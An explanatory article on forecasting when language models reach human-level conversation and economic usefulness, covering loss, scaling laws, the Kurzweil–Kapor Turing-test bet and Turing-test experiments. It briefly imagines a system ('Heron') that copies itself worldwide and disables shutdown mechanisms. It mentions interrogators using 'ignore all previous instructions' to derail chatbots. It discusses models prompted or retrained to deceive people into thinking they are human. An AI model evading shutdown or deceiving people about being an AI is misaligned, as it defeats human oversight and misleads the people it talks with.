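# Forecasting When Language Models Reach Human-Level Conversation and Economic Usefulness

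## What is being forecast, and how it is measured

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is an estimate of when machines will reach a given level of ability or impact. Computer scientists have published such estimates since the field began in the 1950s. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the record in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Expectations had cooled by the end of that period. In a 1973 survey of British and American computer scientists, almost all expected human-level computing to be more than twenty years away. Their guesses fell roughly into three groups: 20 years, 50 years and longer.

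For decades nobody could check many of these forecasts, because no machine came close to what they described. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now hold conversations, pass exams, write software and do some work that people pay for, so we can begin to check the forecasts. This takes care, because forecasters have often measured one thing, such as a test score, to predict another, such as whether a model will be able to do a job or become dangerous.

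### Language models, training and agents

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which might well continue with "blue", "green" or "clear" but almost certainly not with "refrigerator". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Multiplying these probabilities word by word gives the probability of a whole sentence, and an ordinary sentence is far more probable than the same words in scrambled order.

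The simplest language models count how often one word follows another. In a small collection of questions asked of a restaurant-information system in Berkeley, the word "i" appears 2,533 times and is followed by "want" 827 times, so a counting model gives "want" a probability of 0.33 after "i". Counting fails for longer passages because even the entire web lacks most of the long word sequences that a person might write. Large language models therefore use a neural network, which consists of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights.

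The models work with tokens instead of words. A token is a short chunk of text, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. To write a reply, the model picks a token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

Training sets a model's weights. It starts with pre-training, in which an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, which follows, developers reward answers that people prefer or that pass a software check, such as a correct sum or working code.

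The two stages matter for forecasting because one can improve without the other. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to letting models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A forecast based only on how well models predict text omits both sources of improvement.

An agent is a language model set up to take actions with software tools over many steps. For example, it can fill in the form to book a train ticket, while a plain chatbot can only explain how. Developers write code that connects the model to a web browser, files or a memory store. The model outputs a command, the code runs it and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck.

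### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

Researchers measure how well a model predicts by testing it on text it wasn't trained on. They record the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The token's surprise is −log₂(p) bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprise of 0 bits, a token with probability one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds a bit. Cross-entropy loss is the average surprise per token, so a lower loss means better predictions.

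A flip of a fair coin, for example, carries 1 bit of surprise on average, since heads and tails each have probability one half. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and a model assigns heads that probability, heads carries 0.15 bits of surprise and tails 3.32. The average is then 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per flip.

No model can beat that 0.47 floor in the long run, because the coin is that unpredictable. A model with the wrong probabilities does worse. If it treats the coin as fair, its loss is 1 bit a flip. If it is overconfident and gives heads a 99% probability, its loss is about 0.68 bits a flip, because the rare tails now carry a very large surprise. Text has a floor too, since people could always have written something else, but nobody knows exactly where it is.

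Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices, calculated as 2 to the power of the loss in bits. The fair coin has a perplexity of 2, and the biased coin, correctly modelled, has one of about 1.38. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, a set of technical notes, describes perplexity as a kind of branching factor, the number of options at each word. A perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction, which never happens with real writing. A model that assigns every word in its vocabulary the same probability has a perplexity equal to the size of that vocabulary.

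Two loss figures are comparable only if they are measured on the same text and in the same units. Some researchers report loss per word and others per token. Many use natural logarithms, which give a smaller number than base-2 logarithms (bits) for the same performance.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a regular relationship between the resources used to build a model and how well it performs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that cross-entropy loss falls as a power law with model size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation ("compute"). Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Details of the network's design, such as its width or depth, mattered little within a wide range.

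In its basic form the law reads

L(C) = L∞ + a · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the compute, L∞ the floor, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to their data. If both axes of a graph are logarithmic, the excess loss above the floor falls along a straight line. This is what attracts forecasters, since a straight line is easy to extend.

The excess loss falls slowly, though. With an illustrative exponent α of 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the excess loss, and halving the excess takes roughly a million times the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that slopes can differ between experimental regimes and treats the law as a local empirical model. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason for the power law an open question. Extrapolating well past the data therefore means assuming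 that the pattern will hold without a settled theory of why it should.

### Benchmarks and the gap to real use

Even if we could forecast a model's loss perfectly, we still wouldn't know what the model could do. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish intrinsic evaluation, which scores the model by itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which puts the model into an application and measures how much the application improves. Perplexity is the standard intrinsic measure. They consider extrinsic evaluation the only way to know whether an improvement helps with the task at hand, but they say it is often very expensive.

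A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score models, such as exam questions in law and chemistry or software bugs to fix. Benchmarks are a compromise between measuring next-token prediction and running a trial in a real office. Their tasks are more like work than next-token prediction is, and they are far cheaper to run than an office trial.

If a benchmark's questions or answers turn up in the training data, the score partly measures memory. Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes a job hard. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for systems' tendency to do better in controlled tests than in real conditions. They mention an agent whose code ran correctly but needed substantial human repair to its documentation, formatting and quality before a project could use it.

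Benchmark scores don't always follow loss smoothly. For example, models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. A scaling law predicts only loss, so a forecaster who starts from loss still has to estimate benchmark scores from it, and then useful work from those scores.

### Three thresholds

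A forecast's threshold is the level of ability or impact whose date it predicts. Public discussion of "human-level AI" tends to conflate three thresholds: conversing like a human, doing work that people pay for, and being able to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Turing test is a test of conversation, in which judges exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.

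Muehlhauser showed how far the definitions can diverge. For effects on the job market, he suggested forecasting when machines could replace median-skilled workers in 70% of occupations, after up to a year of training, at the cost of a human. For loss of control, he suggested forecasting when a machine could match the 90th-percentile worker in a short list of occupations, including AI research, computer security and negotiation, after one month of training, at any cost. A machine could therefore satisfy either definition without satisfying the other. For example, one that costs a thousand times a human salary fails the job-market definition but may still satisfy the loss-of-control one.

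Conversational ability, economic usefulness and danger can vary independently. Suppose a developer could train a hypothetical system, Heron, in different ways. Trained only to chat, Heron talks so naturally that judges take it for a person, but it makes arithmetic mistakes, loses track of instructions and can't operate software. No firm will pay for it, and it endangers nobody. Trained only on bookkeeping, it reconciles invoices for thousands of paying firms but can't reply to a simple greeting. Trained only to break into computers, it can't hold a conversation and costs far more to run than any customer would pay, yet it can copy itself onto machines around the world and disable the systems people need to stay alive and to shut it down.

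The three thresholds are less separate in real systems than in Heron. People pay for conversation, in customer service for instance, and a very persuasive system might be dangerous for that reason alone. Pre-training on general text also tends to improve many skills at once. The three dates are therefore probably correlated, perhaps strongly, but a forecaster who has dated one threshold still needs evidence for how the other two relate to it.

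### How to read a forecast

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether and when a forecast event has happened. The forecast "Computers will converse as well as people by 2030" has none, because it doesn't specify who judges, for how long, or against which people. Muehlhauser complained that forecasters of high-level machine intelligence, roughly machines that can do most human jobs, rarely defined the level they meant, so pooling their forecasts risked averaging answers to different questions.

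The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts about "artificial general intelligence" that a standing panel made in April and May 2026. It defines the term as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The event to forecast was more than half of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that such a system exists.

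The median expert put the probability of that event at 80%. If it does happen, the median expert's forecast gave 2050 as the median year, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. "Median" has two senses here. In one person's forecast, the median is the year the event is equally likely to come before or after. The median expert's answer is the middle one when the institute ranks all the answers, and half the panel may disagree with it by decades. If the forecast is well calibrated, the true date has a 50% chance of falling between 2039 and 2065.

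These years are also a conditional forecast, meaning they apply only if the panel reaches agreement before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance of that agreement gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% somewhere in the later 2050s. These figures are rough, since multiplying a group's medians may not reproduce what any member believes. A headline that gives 2050 as the date when experts expect artificial general intelligence omits the condition, which makes the date most of a decade too early.

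Ranges deserve as much attention as medians. In 2016, Muehlhauser's 70% interval for high-level machine intelligence ran from about 10 to 120 years. That may well have reflected what he knew, but few events in his lifetime could count against it. We learn more from short-range questions with narrow criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4. On 8 May METR, which runs the measurement, added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours, so most of the growth that experts had expected by December had already been measured before the survey closed.

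The date when an ability exists also differs from the date when people widely use it. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms and households diffusion. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that any forecast of economic impact is a joint forecast of capability and diffusion. Two people may both expect weak growth, one because they think AI will fall short and the other because they think firms will be slow to use capable AI. To separate the two, the survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress in what AI can do by 2030 and asked respondents what the economy would look like under each. Respondents were told that these descriptions covered capabilities and not adoption.

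The lag varies widely between fields. According to Bengio and colleagues, coding assistants reached most software developers within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors. The point of no return, after which people can no longer much reduce the risk from AI, could in principle come before wide adoption, while a system runs at a single company.

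The same three questions therefore apply to every dated forecast about AI. First, what was the threshold, and would two careful readers agree on whether a system had crossed it? Second, did the forecaster extrapolate from a loss curve, a set of benchmark scores, a revenue trend, or a hunch? Muehlhauser found that almost no forecaster had explained enough of their reasoning for a critic to identify the disputed step, so this is sometimes hard to determine. Third, what happened to the extrapolated quantity and to the outcome it was supposed to predict?

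## The bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029

### Turing's forecast

The best-known early forecast about machine conversation comes from Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, and the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The standard Turing test keeps the typed questions but leaves out the part about men and women.

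Turing expected that in about fifty years, so around 2000, an average interrogator would correctly tell the machine from the human at most 70% of the time after five minutes of questions. A machine could meet this mark by winning three games in ten, although guessing alone would make interrogators wrong in five. Turing assumed the machine would have a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes), some 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer of his day. He offered the date as a conjecture but supported it with a rough calculation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so some sixty people working steadily for fifty years might produce a program of about a billion digits.

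No machine had convincingly reached the 30% mark by 2000. In 2014 the organisers of a contest claimed a pass for a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which had persuaded 33% of the judges that it was human. It wrote in English while posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Markus Pantsar, a philosopher at RWTH Aachen University, told the Arabic news site Elaph that this wasn't fair, because the program's failings were roughly those that people expect from a teenager writing in a foreign language (*معركة خاسرة للبشرية*, "A losing battle for humanity", 2026). A 30% mark is low enough that a programmer can reach it by lowering the judges' expectations, without improving the conversation.

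### The terms of the bet

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet, and the winner chooses which charity receives the money. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000.

Kapor conceded in *Why I Think I Will Win* that computers might in principle be creative, but he didn't think this likely enough to justify believing that one could pass the test. He thought people who rate the computer's chances highly do so partly because they underrate human beings. He argued that our bodies ground our experience, that we constantly perceive and act on our surroundings, and that our feelings shape what we can think. This implies that a program with none of these would eventually reveal that it wasn't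 human.

Kurzweil expected researchers to reverse-engineer the human brain and write programs that think as it does, and he believed this research was accelerating. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, he answered Kapor's point about bodies by predicting that machines would have them too, both real and virtual. Neither man's argument depended on next-token prediction, the method that later produced fluent chatbots and whose progress other forecasters tried to extrapolate.

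Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published the rules. They work like this:

1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor (or their stand-ins) each take a seat and together choose a third member who holds a middle position.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges must not know the foils, either personally or by reputation.
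3. Each judge spends two hours exchanging text messages with each of the four candidates. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.
4. Each judge then labels every candidate as human or machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
5. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank has to equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

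The computer must meet both marks. Suppose the judges give it ranks of 2, 2 and 3, for a median of 2, while the foils' medians are 4, 2 and 1. The computer ties with one foil and beats another. It therefore meets the ranking mark, even though no judge ranked it the most human of the four.

The candidates may lie about their histories. The judges and foils must be people without machine-enhanced intelligence, which seems to rule out a judge who consults a chatbot. Kurzweil or a committee member can call for an early test if they raise the money for it, and a final test is due in 2029. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of that year.

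Steps 3 to 5 make up one trial, and every test session has at least three trials, or 72 hours of interviews. The published rules give the pass mark for a trial but don't say how many of the trials a computer has to pass. This matters more than it may seem to. Imagine a perfect imitator, so good that each judge can only rank the four candidates at random and label the bottom one a machine. At least two of the four candidates will always meet the ranking mark, and ties sometimes let in a third or a fourth. The average works out at 2.25, so the computer's chance is 2.25 in 4, or about 56%. (Under these assumptions, any computer that meets the ranking mark has also fooled at least two judges.)

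If one pass in three independent trials is enough, the perfect imitator wins the bet for Kurzweil about 92% of the time. That falls to 59% if it needs two passes and 18% if it needs all three. When the committee writes the detailed rules, it can specify how many passes are required, but that choice could decide the bet.

### Five minutes with two strangers

The best evidence on how close language models have come to passing the Turing test is a series of experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who began the work at the University of California San Diego. In their early two-party tests, each interrogator talked to a single "witness" and decided whether it was a person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games when it was given the best of the prompts tried (the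 written instructions a model receives before the conversation starts). They judged ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, to be human in 22% of games, and actual humans in only 66%.

That last figure shows the weakness of the two-party format. An interrogator who is suspicious of everybody will mark down people and machines alike, and can't compare the two side by side. In a three-party game, the interrogator must choose between a person and a machine. This format also seemed much harder for machines, since interrogators in earlier three-party tests had identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

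*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which first circulated in March 2025, reported on 1,023 games. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw a split screen with a conversation on each side and had up to five minutes to question both witnesses. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the software delayed the machine's replies so that their speed wouldn't give it away. The median game contained eight messages.

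Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that it was human, and included background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers picked this persona because it did best in a pilot study of five prompts and seven models. They then tested it in new games, with hypotheses they had registered in advance, so picking the best prompt from the pilot doesn't explain the result.

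The table gives each system's win rate, the share of its games in which the interrogator picked it over the real person.

| System and prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI), persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta), persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
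| GPT-4o (OpenAI), minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than chance, meaning they judge the machine to be the human about 50% of the time or more. Under this criterion, any machine could pass if bored interrogators simply guessed. The experiment included ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators identified it as the machine often enough to show that most of them were trying.

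GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly above 50% in both groups, so interrogators picked it more often than they picked the human. The evidence for LLaMa is weaker. It won 49 of 108 games (45%) among undergraduates, which is compatible with a true win rate of about 36% to 55%, so it "passed" only in the sense that the experiment didn't show a difference from 50%.

Five minutes split between two conversations is very short, so Jones and Bergen ran the test again with 205 Prolific workers and a fixed 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. GPT-5's lead over the humans was only just statistically significant.

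It is hard to tell whether the extra time helped the interrogators. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5, but it is a different model. LLaMa gives a cleaner comparison because it had the same kind of persona prompt and the same source of interrogators both times. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, but with about 150 games each time, that drop could easily be chance. Still, *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), a critique of such experiments, is right that the models passed by a narrower margin in the longer games, and the bet allows far more time than 15 minutes.

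### Turing's mark and the bet's

These results meet Turing's forecast, about 25 years late. With the persona prompt, interrogators correctly identified the human 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 and 44% against LLaMa, far below his 70% limit. His hardware estimate was much too low for these systems. LLaMa's 405 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up around 6.5 trillion bits, about 6,500 times his figure, although a much smaller program might perform as well.

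Turing's mark is rather easy to reach. Even with the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached it among Prolific workers and only narrowly missed it among undergraduates. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 20 of its 73 games against Prolific workers and would have passed the mark with two more wins. If someone had run this experiment in 2000 with similar interrogators, it might have been debatable whether Turing's forecast came true on time.

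*A Rigorous Turing Test* objects that none of the experiments it reviewed followed Turing's original instructions. The objection is fair for Turing's game, in which a machine passes if interrogators are wrong as often as they are when a man plays against a woman. Jones and Bergen chose the 50% mark themselves. But Turing's forecast specified only that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, and I see little left to dispute on those terms.

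Each judge in the bet talks with the computer for two hours, whereas Jones and Bergen's interrogators split their attention between the computer and a human for 5 or 15 minutes. The 15-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages, and two hours at that pace would produce about 176. A model that invents a life has to keep its jobs, relatives and opinions consistent throughout, and a judge who notices something odd in the first ten minutes can return to it an hour later. Jones and Bergen leave to future work tests that last an hour or more, use expert interrogators, or pay people for getting the answer right.

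The choice of judges may matter as much as the time they have. In the three-party games, interrogators made small talk in 61% of conversations and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The interrogators who did best typed something bizarre or used a known trick for derailing chatbots, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few people tried this, so it's unclear whether the tricks work or whether good interrogators happen to like them. The bet's committee can appoint three judges who know these tricks.

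Evidence is mixed on whether judges can learn to spot language models. In the 2023 experiment, people who knew more about the models and had played more games were better at it. In the three-party experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor regular use of chatbots consistently helped. Undergraduates did better than Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask a supposed fellow student about places to eat on campus.

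An experiment with more participants doesn't necessarily resemble the bet's test more closely. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), for example, had 3,824 participants, but each made only one judgement about answers that people or models had already written, so nobody could ask a follow-up question.

In the three-party games, questions about human experiences were among the least effective that interrogators asked. Kapor's argument that machines lack bodies and feelings implies that such questions should expose them. Jones and Bergen suggest that people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces that a model can easily imitate it. In short conversations, a model can talk like someone with a body, but Kapor may still be right about two hours of expert questioning.

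### What forecasters expect

Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, using the bet's rules to define a pass. On 30 October 2025, the site's forecast was 85%, with 525 forecasters. On Manifold, the play-money market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* was at 60% on 13 July 2025. It pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation declares him the winner.

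On 17 October 2025, the median forecast on a separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was 10 May 2029. The question had 175 forecasters and a displayed range from November 2026 to October 2033. The median implies only a little more than a 50% chance by the end of 2029, well below the 85% for the bet.

The two Metaculus figures needn't contradict each other, since the questions have different rules and drew different forecasters. But the bet also involves a long, adversarial test, and a gap of around 30 points is a lot to attribute to wording. The lower figure seems more reasonable to me for a formal win, because even a perfect imitator could fail through bad luck. All three forecasts predate the May 2026 publication of the 15-minute results.

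### Imitating a person and conversing well

A model that truthfully says it is an AI loses the game in one message, however well it converses otherwise. Turing anticipated a version of this problem. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might think in its own way and fail to pass for a man. Turing considered this objection very strong, but replied that we needn't worry about it if a machine can play the game well. His reply supports what we infer from a pass, but we still learn almost nothing from a failure.

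In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, waits about 30 seconds and gives an answer that is 100 too low. In the imitation game, the delay and the mistake help a machine pass as human, even though they would be faults in a calculator.

Jones and Bergen's results support the objection. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with the minimal prompt and 73% with the persona prompt. The model had the same command of language both times, so the extra 37 points came from instructions about whom to impersonate. With the minimal prompt, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, so the test is a poor measure of conversational ability.

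Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a real person, so to pass the test a model has to hide much of what makes it useful. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and Bergen says it increasingly measures humanlikeness.

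Jones and Bergen argue that the persona doesn't make the pass a mere trick. They say that every AI system needs some kind of instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. They add that a machine can't win on superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person about half the time. The first argument is sound, but the second is weaker than it looks because the real people received no coaching. As Jones and Bergen acknowledge, humans might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

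Passing the test is evidence of some conversational skill, since a model that couldn't follow a conversation would lose to most people, as ELIZA does. But a model could fail for reasons other than poor conversation, such as admitting that it is a computer, displaying more knowledge than a person would have, or using a badly chosen persona. If every computer fails in 2029, Kapor will win the bet, but that result won't show that computers converse badly.

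Honesty may also be a practical obstacle for Kurzweil. Companies have reasons to train their models not to deceive people, and the bet needs a model that will pretend to be human for two hours with each judge. This was no great barrier in the short games. Jones says it is relatively easy to prompt current models to be indistinguishable from humans, and because Meta lets people download LLaMa's weights, others can retrain it to pose as a human. Nobody has shown in these experiments whether such training would hold up against a determined expert for two hours.

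Pantsar also thinks the Turing test puts too much weight on deception. He proposes placing an AI system in an existing community, such as an online group of mathematicians, and questioning the members later. This replaces the interrogation with ordinary cooperation, which is closer to what people want from a colleague. But the members don't know the newcomer is a machine, so the system still has to pass as human.

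A more direct test of conversation would be to tell people which partner is the machine and ask which conversation they found more useful or enjoyable. Jones and Bergen suggest that models which pass could replace people unnoticed in jobs that involve brief exchanges. They may be right, but going unnoticed is often not what the employer is paying for. A customer with a billing problem may care more about getting it fixed than about whether the agent is human or charming.

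## Forecasting human-level language from how well models predict text

A Turing test takes judges, human foils and hours of conversation, so results are infrequent. Cross-entropy loss is far easier to measure, and researchers have reported it for years on the same few collections of text. If a particular loss corresponded to human-level language, a forecaster could extend the trend to estimate when models would reach it. Matthew Barnett, who posted the Metaculus question about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, did this in a 2021 Metaculus essay and arrived at the mid-2020s. In 2023 he and Tamay Besiroglu, at the research institute Epoch, proposed a different threshold based on how much text a judge needs to tell a model from a person.

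### Where the human-level figures came from

Barnett took his threshold from Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. In the early 1950s, Shannon estimated the entropy of English, which is the loss a perfect predictor would reach. He had people guess the next character of a passage after seeing the previous 100, and from their guesses he calculated a lower bound of 0.6 bits per character and an upper bound of 1.3. He warned that the sampling error was considerable. He had also proved the lower bound only for an ideal predictor, whereas his data came from people.

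Many language-model results are reported per word, so Barnett converted bits per character to perplexity per word. Words in the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection for testing language models, average 5.6 characters. At 0.6 bits a character, that makes 3.36 bits a word and a perplexity of 2^3.36, or about 10. At 1.3 bits a character, it makes 7.28 bits a word and a perplexity of about 155. Perplexity grows exponentially with bits, so a modest difference in bits per character produces a large difference in perplexity. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher who collected later estimates, thought theory pointed to about 0.8 bits a character, which gives a perplexity of about 22.

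In *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*, Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017) used a different method and reached a figure near the bottom of this range. They took 400 newspaper sentences, kept the first eight words of each, and had two dozen language models write the rest. For "Wednesday was the first day at school for", one of the simplest models produced "the first time in the first time in the", while a better one wrote "the school's president, who has been". Crowd workers then rated each sentence from 0 (clearly not human) to 3 (clearly human), without knowing which ones people had written.

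A model's score was its number of 3s divided by its number of 0s. The real sentences scored 7.95. The best model scored 3.51 and had a perplexity of 33.6. Shen and colleagues fitted a curve to the models' scores and extended it to 7.95, which it reached at a perplexity of 12. They expected models to reach that perplexity after 10 to 20 more years of research, between 2027 and 2037.

Shen and colleagues pointed out that Shannon's lower bound comes to 11.8 by their own conversion, close to their estimate, but there is no obvious reason for the two quantities to be equal. Shannon was estimating the lowest perplexity a perfect predictor could reach, while Shen and colleagues were estimating the perplexity at which the second half of a sentence looks human. Their curve also had no data between 33.6 and 12.

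### Barnett's eight lines

Barnett gathered record-setting results from Papers With Code, a website where users submit scores. He kept the eight language-modelling datasets that had at least five record-setting papers, including one from 2020 or later. For each dataset, he fitted a straight line to the best loss over time and calculated when the line would cross 0.6 bits per character. His first method used one data point for each new record, while his second used the standing record every 14 days so that long periods without progress also counted.

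| Dataset | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | November 2021 | September 2022 |
| Text8 | March 2022 | March 2025 |
| WikiText-2 | June 2022 | October 2024 |
| enwiki8 | June 2022 | February 2023 |
| Hutter Prize | June 2022 | March 2025 |
| Penn Treebank (words) | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| One Billion Word | January 2029 | April 2027 |
| Penn Treebank (characters) | November 2034 | April 2035 |

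The first method gives a median of 18 June 2022 and a mean of 23 December 2024. The mean is later mainly because of the last two rows. The second method gives a median in December 2024 and a mean in January 2026.

Barnett listed several weaknesses in his forecast. He hadn't estimated the entropy of each dataset and had instead used values near Shannon's 70-year-old figure. The website's records were unreliable and incomplete. He had applied straight lines "blindly", and a better regression might well give different dates. Some of the records came from models with extra training data, which he thought should plausibly count as cheating. He also tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8 bits, which moved each date by a few years at most. His conclusion was less precise than the table suggests. He concluded that either the trends would break down soon or human-level language models would probably arrive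 within a decade or two.

The two Penn Treebank rows are the most worrying part of the table because they use the same collection of text, measured once in words and once in characters, but give dates ten years apart. If models were approaching a single human level, the unit shouldn't matter much, so the true uncertainty is at least a decade. A straight-line trend also can't hold for long, since any falling line eventually predicts a negative loss. Under a scaling law, progress slows as the loss nears its floor.

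When models reach human-level language depends heavily on the threshold used. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, or 0.78 bits per character. By Branwen's threshold of 0.8, it had reached human-level language on that dataset. Yet a year later, Barnett still described human-level language as out of reach.

Barnett's argument for tracking the loss was better than his argument for 0.6. Google researchers had people rate how sensible and specific the replies of their chatbot Meena were, and the ratings correlated strongly with perplexity. Shen and colleagues had found much the same for sentences. Barnett also argued that developers can't easily game perplexity, because the only way to get an excellent score without cheating is to model English extremely well. Other forecasters seem to have found the date plausible. The median of 36 forecasters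 was June 2024 on Metaculus' *When will a language model be developed* (2021), a question about "approximately human-level output" that opened with the essay.

### People are poor at predicting text

"Human-level" could naturally mean that a model predicts text as well as a person does. Small models had already passed that level when Barnett wrote. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, built a website where players guessed each next token of random web pages and saw the right answer after every guess. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which is about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, beat every player.

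Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their accuracy still ranged from 26% to 32%. People did worse than models partly because many tokens are word fragments, which people don't naturally think in. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably, but they couldn't tell how much of this came from removing fragments and how much from removing rare names, which models predict better than people do.

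Models are trained to assign a probability to every token, not just to guess the most likely one. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so a second experiment measured people's perplexity indirectly. Players saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one of them real, and chose from 11 options the probability that the first was real. In principle, such comparisons are enough to work out the probability a person gives the true token. If they consider one rival half as likely as the true token and another a quarter as likely, and rule out everything else, they give the true token a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. The researchers sampled the rivals from a small model, GPT-2-small, to avoid asking about all 50,000 tokens.

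By this measure people again did worse than GPT-2-small. The estimate is rough, because it uses only 120 passages and some players found the scoring confusing. People who are bad at expressing confidence as a number also score worse, however good their sense of language. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge that they have reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high, but no precise figure. They also reject the figure of 12 from Shen and colleagues, mainly because it relies on extending a curve so far beyond the data.

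GPT-2-small outpredicts people who write much better than it does. A writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence, but a predictor has to spread its probability over all the ways strangers might continue it, which depend on details like their spelling habits, their formatting and the names of their colleagues. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge than any person, and that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning.

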